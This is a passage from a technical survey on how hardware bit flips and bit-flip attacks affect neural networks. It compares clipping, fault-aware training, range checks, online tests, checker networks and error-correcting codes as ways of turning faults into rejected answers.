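Clipping limits the size of the weights during training. Training still rewards high confidence, which a network with small weights can reach only by using many of them, so each flip affects a smaller part of the result. Small weights alone would not help, because the errors from flips shrink in the same proportion. Stutz and his co-authors tested this explanation by training a clipped network to aim for a confidence of 0.9 instead of 1. This reduced the pressure to use many weights, and the network's error at a 1% bit flip rate rose from 13.1% to 29.4%.

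Training with flips corrupts a new random set of bits at every step. Earlier methods trained a network on the faults measured in one chip. A network trained on a fixed pattern at a flip rate of 2.5% had an error of 7.9% on that pattern, but its error rose to 14.1% at a rate of 1%, even though every flip at 1% was part of the training pattern. Raising the voltage to make the chip safer, which reduces flips, could therefore make such a network less accurate. Networks trained on random flips did better at lower rates and also tolerated faults measured in real chips. On the chip whose errors run along columns, one such network had an error of 7.3% at a rate of 1.08%.

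These results cover flips in weights only. Low voltage also corrupts the input image and the activations if they share memory with the weights. Flipping 0.5% of the input bits raised the error of the best network in the table to 22.4%, and flipping 0.5% of the activation bits raised it to 19.8%. Training with flips in the weights, input and activations brought both figures below 14% but doubled the error on an undamaged chip to 9.2%.

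### Rare collapses behind a good average

An average over fault patterns can hide a few disastrous ones. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Rotated Robustness*, injected random flips into OPT-125M, a small language model with 8-bit weights, at a bit error rate of 0.03%. They measured perplexity, which indicates how poorly a model predicts the next piece of text. A perplexity of 100 means the model predicts, on average, as poorly as if it were choosing among 100 equally likely continuations.

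Perplexity stayed close to normal in most of 500 trials with different random patterns. In 26 trials, or 5.2%, it rose above 100, and the worst trial reached 6,442. Given 500 trials, the true rate of perplexity above 100 is plausibly between about 3.6% and 7.5%.

A model of this size has roughly 85 million weights in the layers Liu and Chen tested, so each trial flipped about 200,000 bits. Yet when they examined some of the catastrophic trials, they found single flips that could cause the collapse alone. The flips they traced affected weights that multiply the same activation, number 706 in one layer. Its magnitude reached about 6, while neighbouring activations mostly stayed between −0.2 and 0.2. The error that a damaged weight adds to the next layer equals the change in the weight times the activation, so the same flip adds about 30 times as much error there as it would with an activation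 of 0.2. Storing weights as integers limits how much a flip can change a weight, but it doesn't limit the size of the activation.

Their remedy mixes the activations so that no single one dominates, and adjusts the weights to match. They saw no collapse in 1,000 trials with random flips, which puts the true collapse rate below about 0.3% at 95% confidence.

High perplexity means that the model gave the correct continuation a low probability, but it does not show whether a rejector would have detected the damage. The model may have been unsure of every continuation, in which case a confidence threshold would help, or confident in a wrong one.

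Hong et al. found equally uneven results when they simulated Rowhammer attacks on VGG16 by an attacker who could not choose which bits to flip. They made 25 runs with recorded flips from each of 12 memory set-ups. On the most vulnerable memory, 24 of the 25 runs caused serious damage. On another, only one run did, but its single flip destroyed more than 99.9% of the network's accuracy. If the other 24 runs had lost nothing, the average loss would have been 4%, so an average can hide a near-total failure.

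The net loss in accuracy can also understate how many new mistakes bit flips cause, because some flips correct mistakes the undamaged network made. The new mistakes matter more for safety than the net loss. *Edge AI Trustworthiness* (2025) reports that in an integer version of LeNet, a small digit network, corrections offset almost 40% of the new mistakes, leaving a net accuracy loss of 0.06%. If that figure means percentage points, flips made about 0.10% of the answers wrong and corrected about 0.04%.

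The same study describes two earlier experiments on LeNet with 8-bit signed integers that reached opposite conclusions about whether the dangerous flips are those from 0 to 1 or those from 1 to 0. The usual encoding of signed integers makes either result possible. It stores 3 as 00000011 and −3 as 11111101. Flipping the top bit turns 3 into −125, a change from 0 to 1, and turns −3 into 125, a change from 1 to 0. The rule that only flips from 0 to 1 do serious damage therefore holds for floating-point weights but not for integers.

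### How serious the wrong answers are

*Characterizing Deep Learning Neural Network Failures* (Laskar, Rahman and colleagues, 2022) compared the mistakes that faults cause with those that undamaged networks make. The type of mistake matters because a car may still brake if its network mistakes a bus for a taxi, but may not if the network mistakes it for an albatross.

The classes in two image collections, ImageNet and CIFAR-100, were grouped by how a self-driving car should react to them. People, large animals, vehicles and buildings went into important groups that call for different reactions. The remaining classes, such as household objects and small animals, went into a harmless group. A mistake counted as safety-critical if it moved an object from one important group to another, or to the harmless group. Mistaking a flower for a boy did not count, since the car would only be too cautious.

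The team then flipped one random bit in the output of one random layer per run. Each network received 3,000 faults on correctly classified images and 3,000 on misclassified ones. Between 96% and 99% of the faults left the label unchanged. When the label did change, the change was safety-critical in 26% of cases on ImageNet and 37% on CIFAR-100. These shares were 4.1 and 2.3 times as high as among the same networks' ordinary mistakes. Ordinary mistakes tend to confuse things that look alike, such as a baby and a girl, while a flipped bit is unrelated to the content of the image.

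The factor of 4.1 applies only after a fault has changed the label. Without any fault, the ImageNet networks misclassified about 25% of images, and about 6% of those mistakes were safety-critical, or about 1.6% of all images. An injected fault changed the label in about 2% of runs, and 26% of those changes were critical, or about 0.5% of runs with a fault. Critical label changes were thus less common in runs with an injected fault than critical mistakes were in ordinary runs, and most real runs have no fault at all. Fault-induced mistakes are worse on average, but the comparison does not show that they cause more danger overall.

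Laskar and colleagues counted label changes relative to the fault-free label, which was sometimes already wrong. Their networks could not reject inputs, so the number of critical changes is an upper limit on how many a system with a rejector would have accepted.

### Missed malware and false alarms

Malware detectors show more directly which way faults push the answers, because their two possible mistakes have very different consequences. *Silent Blindness* (Zeraatkar, Kamran and colleagues, 2026) studied detectors built into a chip, which read counters of the processor's activity and label each running program harmless or malicious. The system lets programs labelled harmless keep running and sends those labelled malicious to a slower software check.

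A false alarm in this arrangement resembles a rejection, because the detector's decision is not final and another part of the system takes over, with some overhead. A missed malicious program corresponds to a wrong acceptance, because nothing examines it further.

The team injected two kinds of fault. One forced a single decision inside the detector permanently to one value, as a broken circuit would, and the other flipped one bit of a stored parameter. They tested each damaged detector on the same 7,400 program records and assigned the fault to the first category that fitted:

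- **Noisy:** the detector produces a malformed output, which a simple check can catch.
- **Evasion:** the share of malware it catches falls by at least 5 percentage points.
- **Denial of service:** the share of harmless programs it flags rises by at least 5 points.
- **Silent:** both shares change by less than 0.1 points.
- **Degraded:** anything else.

These are the average results for the three largest families of detector, over the configurations for which the experiments ran to completion:

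| Type of detector | Evasion | Denial of service | Silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision trees | 5.7% | 2.5% | 70.2% |
| Lists of rules | 5.4% | 3.2% | 65.4% |
| Weight-based, including small neural networks | 14.3% | 16.3% | 30.9% |

In trees, faults caused serious evasion more than twice as often as a serious rise in false alarms, so trees failed more often away from rejection than towards it. In weight-based detectors, the two harms were almost equally common, but a given fault was far more likely to do serious harm of either kind. The counts slightly understate false alarms relative to evasion for both types of detector, because a fault that caused both counted only as evasion.

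The difference between the families comes from how they spread their decisions. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions, most of which affect few programs. One tree using four counters had 3,910 possible fault sites, and 3.9% of the faults caused evasion. The worst fault cut the share of malware it caught from 97.0% to 36.9%. Faults near the root, the question applied to every program, did the most damage. A linear detector with the same four counters had only 25 fault sites, but 28% of its faults caused evasion, including one bit flip that made it miss all malware, and another 44% caused denial of service.

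A silent fault does little immediate harm, but it also gives no sign that the detector is damaged. Zeraatkar and colleagues calculate that noticing a change of 0.1 points would take more than 70,000 labeled programs, which a detector in use doesn't have. A silent fault can also change individual answers, for example by making the detector miss one malicious program and catch another that it used to miss.

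Combining several detectors removed most of the risk of evasion. Bagging trains ten versions of a detector and gives each an equal vote, so one faulty member can change the result only when the others are almost evenly split. It reduced the share of evasion faults in 26 of 27 comparisons. With bagging, no fault the team tried caused evasion in any of the 13 detectors compared using four counters. AdaBoost, which gives some members more weight than others, increased the share in two comparisons, because a fault in a heavily weighted member can still decide the vote.

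All of these faults were injected into a model of the detector's structure instead of the finished circuit, and the 7,400 records were the same ones used to check the undamaged detectors. The percentages compare designs under those conditions and do not predict how often a chip in use would miss malware.

### Crashes and lock-ups

Some faults stop the program, so the surrounding system receives no answer. This is the kind of failure that fail-controlled design aims for, provided that something detects the missing answer.

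Gongye and Fei (2024), in *One Flip Away from Chaos*, looked at the whole file that a device loads, including the instructions and settings around the weights. They took a small 8-bit digit network compiled for a commercial accelerator chip, flipped each of its roughly 47,000 bits in turn and ran the result on the real device. They did the same with a version of the network in TorchScript, a file format for running networks on ordinary processors. A loss of accuracy counted as severe if it reached 20% of the original accuracy:

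| Effect of one flip | Accelerator | TorchScript |
|---|---|---|
| No change in accuracy | 63.9% | 58.1% |
| Minor loss of accuracy | 14.9% | 1.5% |
| Severe loss of accuracy | 4.5% | 0.1% |
| Program stops with an error | 8.7% | 40.0% |
| Whole device locks up | 8.1% | 0.3% |

On the accelerator, a flip was almost four times as likely to stop the program or the device as to cause a severe loss of accuracy. For TorchScript, the ratio was about 400 to 1, because the file contains readable program text and the software does not run text it cannot interpret.

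Flips in the weights, by contrast, never caused a crash or a lock-up on the accelerator, and most barely changed the accuracy. A few flips in the last layer's biases, the constants added to the class scores, reduced it substantially. The worst lowered accuracy from 93% to 46%, while the program kept returning labels.

Weights and biases made up only a tenth of this small file. In a large network they make up nearly all of the file, so visible failures should become rare. The simulated Rowhammer attacks on VGG16 fit this expectation. The flips could hit any of the program's memory, yet only 6 of the 300 runs crashed, while an average of 15.6 of the 25 runs on each memory seriously damaged the answers.

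The severe losses on the accelerator came largely from bit flips in the scale factors in its instructions, which are as silent as flips in the weights but far more damaging. In an example from Gongye and Fei, a factor of 134 becomes 6 when its top bit flips. The layer divides its results by this factor, so they come out about 22 times too large, and most end up at the highest or lowest value that 8 bits can hold. In ResNet-18, a larger network for ImageNet, more than half of the layers were vulnerable enough that flipping the top bit of that one layer's scale factor reduced the network's accuracy to the level of guessing.

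A crash also differs from a rejection in how long it lasts. A rejector withholds one doubtful answer and then handles the next input, but a crashed program gives no answers until something restarts it. If the flipped bit is in the stored file, a restart will not help. For their experiment, Gongye and Fei had to build a monitor on a separate computer that detected when the device had frozen and reset it. A vehicle would need similar equipment before a freeze could count as a safe failure.

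### Spreading a class over thousands of bits

Hyperdimensional classifiers also limit the effect of a flip, by making every stored bit equally unimportant. They turn each input into a very long list of numbers, often 10,000 or more. In the simplest version, every number is +1 or −1 and takes one bit. Training adds up the lists of the examples in each class to form one list per class. To label a new input, the classifier compares the input's list with each class's list and picks the class with the most similar one.

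The similarity between two lists of +1s and −1s is the average of their entry-by-entry products, so identical lists score 1 and unrelated lists score about 0. Flipping each entry of one list with probability p multiplies the similarity by 1 − 2p on average, as it does the vote margin in a lookup-table network. Suppose an input has a similarity of 0.50 to the right class and 0.40 to the nearest wrong one. If 10% of the entries in the input's list flip, these fall to about 0.40 and 0.32. With 10,000 entries, the standard deviation around each value is only 0.006, so the right class almost certainly still wins.

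*DistHD* (Wang, Huang and Imani, 2023) reports that its classifier of this type was on average 12.9 times as robust to hardware errors as leading neural networks. It also needs only an eighth as many entries as comparable methods. The shorter lists save memory but give up some of the protection, because they increase chance variation. With 1,250 entries instead of 10,000, the standard deviation in the example rises from 0.006 to 0.017, which is still small compared with a gap of 0.08.

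The classifier in Wang and colleagues always returns the most similar class, so a robustness ratio doesn't measure rejections. Based on the arithmetic, a rejector would probably suit this design well, because the similarity to every class falls towards zero as flips accumulate. A fixed threshold of 0.35 would accept the input in the example at p = 10% and reject it at p = 20%, where its similarity to the right class is 0.30 and the answer is probably still correct. The system would start to reject inputs before it made many mistakes, but it would also reject answers it could have used. This holds for random flips in lists of single bits. Lists of floating-point numbers would again have exponents that a flip can corrupt.

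### Confidence after a fault

For neural networks, the effect of flips on a confidence threshold depends on the confidence of the damaged network's answers. Fault studies seldom report it. Stutz and his co-authors do give the average confidence of several 8-bit networks before and after 1% of their weight bits flip:

| 8-bit network | Confidence before | Confidence after | Error before | Error after |
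|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust quantisation | 97.4% | 78.4% | 4.3% | 32.1% |
| Clipped to ±0.15 | 96.9% | 88.4% | 4.4% | 13.1% |
| Clipped to ±0.05 | 95.9% | 94.7% | 5.4% | 7.2% |
| Clipped to ±0.15, trained to aim for 0.9 | 88.2% | 47.6% | 4.7% | 29.4% |

Confidence fell in every network, and much further in the two whose error rose to about 30% than in the other two. This is encouraging, because a threshold works only if damage lowers confidence. In the network without clipping, however, confidence fell too little. After the flips, it averaged 78.4%, while accuracy was 67.9%.

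The reported averages combine right and wrong answers, so they do not show how many errors a threshold would reject. If the unclipped network's right answers kept a confidence of 0.97, the wrong ones must have averaged 0.39 to give the reported mean, and a threshold of 0.9 could reject them all. If the wrong answers had a confidence of 0.97 instead, the right ones must have averaged 0.70, and the same threshold could accept every error and reject every correct answer. Both cases fit the published figures. The truth probably lies between them, but wrong acceptances could be anywhere from 0% to 32% of all inputs.

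The averages do imply many rejections for the network trained with a target of 0.9. Its average confidence was 0.476, and with ten classes the confidence in the chosen label cannot fall below 0.1. At most 54% of its answers could therefore have had a confidence of 0.8 or more, so a threshold of 0.8 would reject at least 46%. Since 70.6% of the answers were still right, the threshold would reject correct answers for at least 17% of all inputs. The network's error was close to that of the unclipped network, but its average confidence was much lower, so two networks with similar accuracy under faults may behave very differently once they can reject.

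A bit flip in a floating-point weight can cause errors that no confidence threshold will catch. Suppose the last layer multiplies an activation by a weight of 0.3 and adds the result to the score for "truck". If the weight's top exponent bit flips, the weight becomes about 10³⁸. For an image that gives an activation of 0.5, the "truck" score rises to about 5 × 10³⁷, and the softmax function assigns that class a confidence of 1. The same happens for every image that gives a small positive activation at that point. An activation above about 3.3 pushes the score past the largest number the format can hold, and the confidence becomes undefined. If the activation is zero, the answer does not change.

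## Fault injection: turning faults into rejections

Even when a flipped exponent bit makes a network give a wrong label a confidence of 1, it often also produces activations far larger than normal. Existing checks look for signs of faults in the activations, the stored weights or the network's response to a test input. Most experiments measure how often a check detects an injected fault. Hardly any then withhold the network's answer, so readers usually have to infer from the alarms which answers would have been rejected.

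### Activations outside their normal range

The simplest check flags any activation outside its layer's bounds, which are the smallest and largest values recorded while an undamaged network processes ordinary data. *Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks* tested this check on three image networks that used 32-bit floating-point numbers, with bounds taken from 143,000 training images. The upper bound varied by layer, from 1 to 45 in ResNet-50 and from 65 to 170 in AlexNet. The check raised no false alarms on the test images when the networks were undamaged.

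Their fault model separates flips in weights, which persist from image to image, from flips in activations, which disappear when the next image overwrites them. In the detection experiment, the team flipped one random bit per image, made 10,000 such injections and repeated the whole run ten times:

| Network and place of the flip | Runs in which a correct label turned wrong | Runs with an alarm | Wrong labels that raised no alarm | Alarms where the label stayed correct |
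|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, weights | 1.8% | 1.9% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| ResNet-50, activations | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.0% | 2.0% |
| VGG-16, weights | 2.4% | 2.7% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| VGG-16, activations | 1.6% | 2.0% | 0.0% | 17.1% |
| AlexNet, weights | 2.2% | 2.4% | 1.1% | 0.0% |
| AlexNet, activations | 1.3% | 1.5% | 0.6% | 8.3% |

The last two columns are shares of the wrong labels and of the alarms. Rejecting every input that raised an alarm would stop about 99% or more of the errors these faults caused. Even in AlexNet, which had the most misses, only about two weight faults in 10,000 would make the system accept a wrong label.

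Bit flips in weights caused almost no needless alarms because nearly all the damage came from the top exponent bit, and a flip there usually produces either an enormous activation or no visible effect. Activations vary more from image to image, and a flip in one of their lower exponent bits can push a value slightly past its bound without changing the label. Such flips caused the 17% of VGG-16 alarms that were needless.

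The range check also misses undefined values. Flipping the top exponent bit of an activation between 1 and 2 sets all eight exponent bits to 1, which usually gives "not a number". Like an undefined confidence, this value is neither above nor below any bound, so it doesn't set off the range alarm. The published rates fit this explanation. Among runs with infinite or undefined values, most also set off the range alarm when the flip was in a weight, but only 12% to 17% did when it was in an activation. The team therefore monitored infinite and undefined values separately, and a real system would need both checks.

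### Repairing the value or withholding the answer

A designer can handle an out-of-range value by clipping it or by raising an alarm. Clipping replaces the value and lets the network continue, so the surrounding system receives an ordinary label with no sign that anything went wrong. An alarm allows the system to reject the input. The detection results above describe what an alarm could achieve, but the team's other experiments measured clipping.

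The study compared five repairs for oversized values. An existing method called Ranger lowers an oversized value to the upper bound, which leaves the false signal at the greatest strength the layer normally reaches. Clipper removes the signal by setting the value to zero. Backflip estimates what the value was before the flip. If a value is more than 2⁶⁴ times its bound, only a flip in the top exponent bit can be responsible and the original must have been below 2, so Backflip sets it to zero. It replaces values between 2 and 2⁶⁴ times the bound with 2, and smaller excesses with the bound itself. Of the last two methods, one rescales the oversized values and the other replaces them with averages from undamaged parts of the same layer.

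For these tests, the team flipped only sign and exponent bits, which made errors about four times as common. Ten flips in the weights made at least half of the correct labels wrong in the unprotected networks. With Clipper or Backflip, that share fell to about 1% or less. Ten flips in the activations made at least 32% of the labels wrong without protection and fewer than 0.5% with either method. Ranger protected less well against bit flips in the weights, particularly in VGG-16 and AlexNet.

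Clipping kept the service running and prevented most of the errors, but it gave no warning about the few that remained. With ten damaged weights, VGG-16 and AlexNet also still failed visibly, producing infinite or undefined values in 22% and 26% of runs. In those runs, the system has to withhold an answer or get one elsewhere. A designer could clip every oversized value and also reject the answer when clipping occurs in many places, but these experiments did not test such a rule.

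The team also checked whether the errors that remained after clipping were unusually dangerous. They used traffic-camera images and counted an error as critical if the network assigned an object to a less vulnerable group, such as by labelling a pedestrian "car" or "background". Damaged weights mostly pushed labels towards "car", while damaged activations mostly pushed them towards "background". With clipping, the proportion of errors that were critical was similar to or lower than the proportion without protection.

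### A safety argument that relies on a fallback

*Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks* arranges these results as a structured argument. The system is safe enough if it detects critical faults, mitigates them and does not make the remaining errors more severe. For each type of fault, the team define

risk = P(fault) × [(1 − P(detection)) + (1 − P(mitigation))] × severity

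and add up the results over all types. The bracket counts a fault twice if the system neither detects nor mitigates it, so it errs on the side of caution. With detection and mitigation both at 99%, it comes to 0.02.

The argument holds only under its stated assumptions: the simulated flips resemble real ones, the number format has eight exponent bits, separate data is available for setting the bounds, and a fallback exists for infinite and undefined results. The team suggest another classifier, an emergency stop or a second run of the same calculation as the fallback. A second run helps if the fault was in a temporary activation, but a fault in a stored weight will cause the same failure again unless the system first reloads the weights. The team treat halting as harmless to safety but accept that frequent halts reduce availability.

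### Testing the device with a known input

An alternative is to give the network a fixed input from time to time and compare its response with the one it gave when it was healthy. Ahmed and Tahoori (2023), in *One-Shot Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks Based on Distribution Shift Detection*, designed such a test for memristor chips, which store weights as electrical conductances and do the multiplication inside the memory. They adjust an image until the healthy network's logits have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Damage to the weights shifts the mean μ or the standard deviation σ. They measure the shift with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another. For two bell-shaped distributions, it reduces here to

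D = −ln σ + (σ² + μ²)/2 − 1/2

D is close to 0 for a healthy network. If the standard deviation σ rises to 1.1 and μ stays at 0, D is 0.0097. The device fails when D reaches a preset threshold. A change of about 1% in σ is enough to reach a threshold of 10⁻⁴.

Ahmed and Tahoori simulated 1,000 damaged chips at each fault rate for each of six ImageNet networks with 8-bit weights:

| Share of weight bits flipped | Damaged chips detected, lowest to highest among the six networks |
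|---|---|
| 0.02% | 98.6% to 99.9% |
| 0.025% | 99.3% to 99.9% |
| 0.033% | 99.5% to 100% |
| 0.05% | 99.9% to 100% |
| 0.1% | 100% |

Even the lowest fault rate flips about 19,000 bits in ResNet-18, so these results do not show whether the test would detect a single flip. Lowering the detection threshold from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁷ raised detection from just over 99% to 100% at three fault rates. In a simulation, the stricter threshold causes no false alarms, because an undamaged network always gives exactly the same output for the same input. On a real chip, conductances drift with temperature, so a very low threshold might flag devices that still work well. The results include no false-alarm rate to show whether this would happen.

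A later version of the test, from *Few-Shot Testing* (Ahmed and Tahoori, 2024), uses an image chosen to make the healthy network's logits as similar to each other as possible. Damage spreads the logits apart, and the device fails the test when their standard deviation exceeds the healthy value by a set margin. The test caught every damaged network once accuracy had fallen by 1% to 2%, but missed up to 5% of damaged networks when the drop was 0.5% or less. The margin needs to be chosen carefully, since raising it from 0.42 to 0.46 for one network cut detection of simulated conductance errors from 99.9% to 1.8%.

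Both tests assess the device rather than any particular answer. Ahmed and Tahoori pause normal operation to run the test. If the network fails, the operator recalibrates or retrains it and tests it again, and replaces the hardware if that does not help. A damaged network keeps producing answers until the next test. A camera that processes 30 images a second and runs the test once a minute could deliver up to 1,800 answers before the test detects the damage.

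After a failed test, the system withholds all answers, including correct ones. If damage has lowered accuracy from 92.6% to 91.6%, this rejects 916 correct answers for every 84 errors. That reduces the average loss only if the loss from a rejection is less than 0.084 times the loss from a wrong answer. Slight damage therefore justifies scheduling a repair but seldom justifies stopping at once. Until the repair, a check on individual answers, such as the range alarm, is better suited to deciding which ones to withhold.

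### A second network

Two networks can also check each other. *NAPER* (Rajagede, Santriaji and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that runs each input through two networks with the same architecture but separately trained weights, then averages their outputs. The system also stores the sum of each pair of corresponding weights. Before it uses a layer, it checks that the pairs still add up to the stored sums. If they do not, it compares the total of each network's weights in that layer with a stored checksum to identify the damaged network.

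The system can also use the stored sums to repair a damaged weight. Suppose two corresponding weights are 50 and −20, with a stored sum of 30. If a bit flip turns the 50 into −78, the pair no longer adds up to 30, and the checksum shows that the first network is damaged. The system can then restore the 50 by subtracting −20 from 30. Until the system has time for this repair, it uses only the undamaged network's answer, so it does not have to reject the input.

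Rajagede and colleagues measured accuracy and missed deadlines but not rejections. On a small computer processing four images a second, their system met every deadline during repeated fault injection, although accuracy dipped while one network was unavailable. A competing scheme that reloaded clean weights from disk missed some deadlines. The team scored a missing answer as a random guess among ten classes, so their accuracy curves do not separate missing answers from wrong labels.

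NAPER needs about 201% more memory than a single network, compared with 200% more for triple modular redundancy, the traditional method in which three identical copies vote. Two different networks were more accurate together than identical copies, by 4.2% on average under the tightest deadlines. NAPER also ran about 40% faster than triple modular redundancy.

The repair works only if the flips in a layer are confined to one of the two networks or to the stored sums. Rajagede and colleagues injected flips at bit error rates of up to 10⁻⁵. At the highest rate, a ResNet-20 with 270,000 weights of 32 bits would suffer about 86 flips in each copy, spread over 20 layers. If flips struck both networks and the stored sums independently, most layers would fail this condition. The method therefore suits faults that stay within one region of memory better than errors scattered evenly by low voltage.

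A smaller checker network takes less memory. DeepDyve trains a compact network to imitate the main one, runs both on every input, and repeats the main network's calculation whenever their labels differ. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues, 2026) tested this scheme with a checker half the size of the main network. When neither network was damaged, it raised false alarms on 9% of inputs. That rate is tolerable if an alarm only triggers a second calculation, but it would be high if every alarm led to a rejection, since the rejection rules described earlier often aim to reject no more than 1% or 5% of correct answers.

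### Monitoring activity inside the chip

A range check uses only the extremes of a layer's activations. Rahaman, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026), in *BARE-AI*, add counters to the chip that record a fuller description of each layer, including the share of activations near zero, their total energy, how often extreme values occur and how far the pattern has drifted from a stored healthy profile. A classifier trained on healthy and damaged runs then decides whether the network's weights are intact. How well it does depends on which part of a floating-point number the flip has hit:

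| Bits that flip | False alarms | Damaged runs missed |
|---|---|---|
| Exponent | 2–3% | 1–2% |
| Sign | 5% | 5–7% |
| Fraction | 10–15% | 15–20% |

The monitor was best at catching the flips most likely to cause wrong labels. Flips in the fraction change a weight only slightly, so the missed flips in the last row should rarely lead to wrong labels. Rahaman and colleagues did not count how many missed flips changed an answer.

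In another test, they injected a few random flips, with 200 trials per setting. Detection accuracy rose from 91.3% for one flip to 97.4% for eight, and false alarms fell from 4.2% to 2.9%. The accuracy for one flip is hard to reconcile with the results by bit position. Fraction bits make up 72% of a 32-bit number, and detection accuracy for them was only 70% to 75%. Weighting the accuracy for each of the three bit groups by its number of bits gives an expected accuracy of about 79% for a single random flip. The two experiments almost certainly differed in their mix of flips or their conditions, so the 91.3% figure needs confirmation.

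Nearly all runs in operation are healthy, so even a low false alarm rate can produce far more false alarms than real ones. If one run in 10,000 involves damaged weights and the monitor raises a false alarm in 4% of healthy runs, it produces about 400 false alarms for every real one. A system that rejected an answer at each alarm would reject mostly good answers. Requiring several alarms in a row would help, since a damaged weight stays damaged. If false alarms were independent, three healthy runs in a row would all trigger one only 0.0064% of the time. But they may not be independent, because consecutive camera images look alike and an unusual scene could set off the monitor repeatedly.

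After an alarm, BARE-AI can alert the operator, stop the affected part of the chip or try to repair the weights. It repairs them by finding the layers whose activity has changed most and resetting each layer's most extreme weights to that layer's average. In ResNet-18, 15 bit flips reduced accuracy from 69.8% to 0.1%, and the repair restored it to 67.4%. The repair was much less successful with language models. Llama-3.2-1B fell from 67.3% to 22% after 100 flips and recovered only to 27%. Withholding the answer would have been safer in that case, because the repaired model was still wrong almost three times out of four.

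Flipped signs are also difficult to repair this way. Weights usually centre on zero, so changing 0.3 to −0.3 leaves the weight about as far from the average as before. The repair therefore resets both the flipped weight and undamaged weights of the same size, or neither. After 100 sign flips in large weights, the repair raised ResNet-18's accuracy on an easier task from 29.3% to 46.9%, compared with 93.1% before the flips.

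The monitor adds less than 3% to the chip's energy use, less than 4% to its area and about 10% to the time per answer. These figures are for a very small neural network that the team designed for the chip. The detection results come from a larger combination of three classifiers, which ran in software on a graphics processor. The small version's ability to detect faults has not yet been measured.

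### When the check fails along with the network

All these checks depend on some part of the system staying intact or on damage leaving a recognisable trace. Abumandour and colleagues tested two of them against an attacker who flipped bits in the biases. They used six convolutional networks with 8-bit weights and counted an attack as successful if it reduced accuracy to the level of always predicting the most common class.

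Range clipping did not lower the success rate on any of the six networks. An 8-bit network already confines its activations to a fixed range, and in 91% of the layers the recorded bounds were the two ends of that range, so a damaged activation sits at the bound without crossing it. Stricter bounds for each channel of a layer reduced the success rate on ResNet-50 from 89.8% to 66.5%, but on the other five networks it stayed at 96.8% or higher. The results do not contradict those of the Intel team, who used random flips and limited their argument to formats with eight exponent bits, but they show that this limit is important.

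The checker network failed differently. After 20 flips in the main network and 20 in the checker, the system flagged more than 96% of inputs. Abumandour and colleagues call this the false-positive rate, but the term is misleading because the main network was damaged and most of its labels were presumably wrong. DeepDyve responds to a flag by running the main network again. The flips were still in memory, so the second run produced the same useless answer and corrected nothing.

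If the system had rejected the flagged inputs instead, it would have accepted wrong labels on fewer than 4% of inputs. Let a wrong answer have a loss of 1 and a rejection a loss of ρ. If the damaged network is right 10% of the time, answering every input gives an average loss of 0.90. Rejecting 96% of inputs gives at most 0.04 + 0.96ρ, which is lower whenever ρ is below about 0.9, so flagging nearly every input is a safe failure by this measure.

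Rejecting 96% of inputs is also an almost complete loss of service, which may be exactly what the attacker wanted. Any fallback must then supply nearly every answer without relying on the damaged memory. The correct answers disappear all at once rather than gradually. The sudden rise in the rejection rate from 9% to 96% is a useful sign of a fault, since ordinary changes in the input would rarely cause it. An operator can then treat the device as faulty, reload both networks from a protected copy, and take the device out of service if the flips return.

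### Correcting the bits and continuing to answer

Many engineers would rather repair memory errors than reject anything. They can use error-correcting codes, which store extra check bits that let the hardware work out which bits have flipped. A common code adds eight check bits to every 64 data bits, which takes 12.5% more memory. It corrects any single flip in the 72-bit word and detects, but cannot correct, any two. If flips are independent, about one word in four million has two or more flips at a bit error rate of 10⁻⁵. At a rate of 1%, 16% of words do, and 3.6% have at least three, which can make the code change a bit that was correct. The code therefore works well for occasional flips from radiation but not for memory run at very low voltage.

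*SANAI*, which two members of the BARE-AI team co-wrote, uses a much stronger code without taking up more memory. It damages one layer at a time to find those that most affect the network's accuracy. It then protects the highest bits of the weights in those layers and stores the check bits in the lowest bits of weights elsewhere, where small changes have little effect. In its main version, each block contains 48 weight bits and 88 check bits, and the code can correct up to 12 flips. At a bit error rate of 12%, the 48 weight bits have 5.8 flips on average, and about 0.35% of blocks exceed the limit, compared with about 15% at a bit error rate of 20%.

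On CIFAR-10, a protected ResNet-18 kept an accuracy of 94.5% at a bit error rate of 6% and 93.1% at 12%, while the unprotected network had fallen to chance accuracy by a bit error rate of 8%. On ImageNet, a protected ResNet-50 reached 80.9% at a bit error rate of 12%, less than two percentage points below its accuracy at 1%. No confidence threshold could match these results, because rejecting inputs cannot add correct answers.

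The experiments with random errors placed flips only in the protected layers and assumed that the layers holding the check bits had no errors. In the CIFAR-10 network, the protected layers contain 19.3% of the weights, so an error rate of 12% there amounts to about 2.3% of all weight bits. If the check bits were exposed to the same rate, a block of 136 bits would have about 16 flips on average, more than the code can correct. Low voltage usually affects a whole memory, so the 12% figure is not directly comparable with results for networks in which flips could occur in any weight.

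Space also limits protection, because the clean layers can hold enough hidden check bits for at most about 48% of a network's weights. Flips in the rest go uncorrected. In one test, the code repaired every protected block, but only 10% of the weights were protected, so 500 chosen flips still reduced an ImageNet ResNet-18 to 1.5% accuracy.

When correction does not repair every flipped bit, a system without a reject option keeps answering. In one experiment, the language model Qwen2.5-7B had no way to decline a question. Its score on a multiple-choice test fell from 77.9% before any flips to 51.9% at a bit error rate of 6%, despite the protection. Some of its check bits were in damaged layers.

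A circuit that checks the weights as the chip loads them added only 0.41% to the area and 0.63% to the dynamic power of a small accelerator, but it detects errors and leaves the repair to software. A version that repaired them in hardware needed a buffer as large as the entire weight file. When a block contained more flips than its error-correcting code could handle, this version silently made a wrong correction in 44% to 47% of cases.

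For faults within the code's capacity, correction is better than rejection, especially where no safe fallback exists. Correction does not help with altered inputs or the network's ordinary mistakes, since a network with perfectly restored weights still makes those mistakes. For faults beyond the code's capacity, the system also needs a rejection rule, which can use the decoder's reports of blocks it cannot repair. The decoder may miss nearly half of the overloaded blocks, but severe damage overloads many at once. If it misses each one independently with a probability of 47%, the chance that it misses all of ten overloaded blocks is about 0.05%. It would therefore almost always report at least one, and the system could stop answering until it had reloaded the weights.

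## Experiments that combine attacks and faults

A rejection rule that works against attacks and faults separately could still fail when both occur at once, such as when a vehicle's camera captures an altered road sign while its chip has a fault. The ideal experiment would fix a confidence threshold and plot rejections and wrong acceptances as the attack budget and the bit error rate increase together. No published study appears to have done this. The few that combine attacks and faults usually report accuracy, so readers have to infer the rejections.

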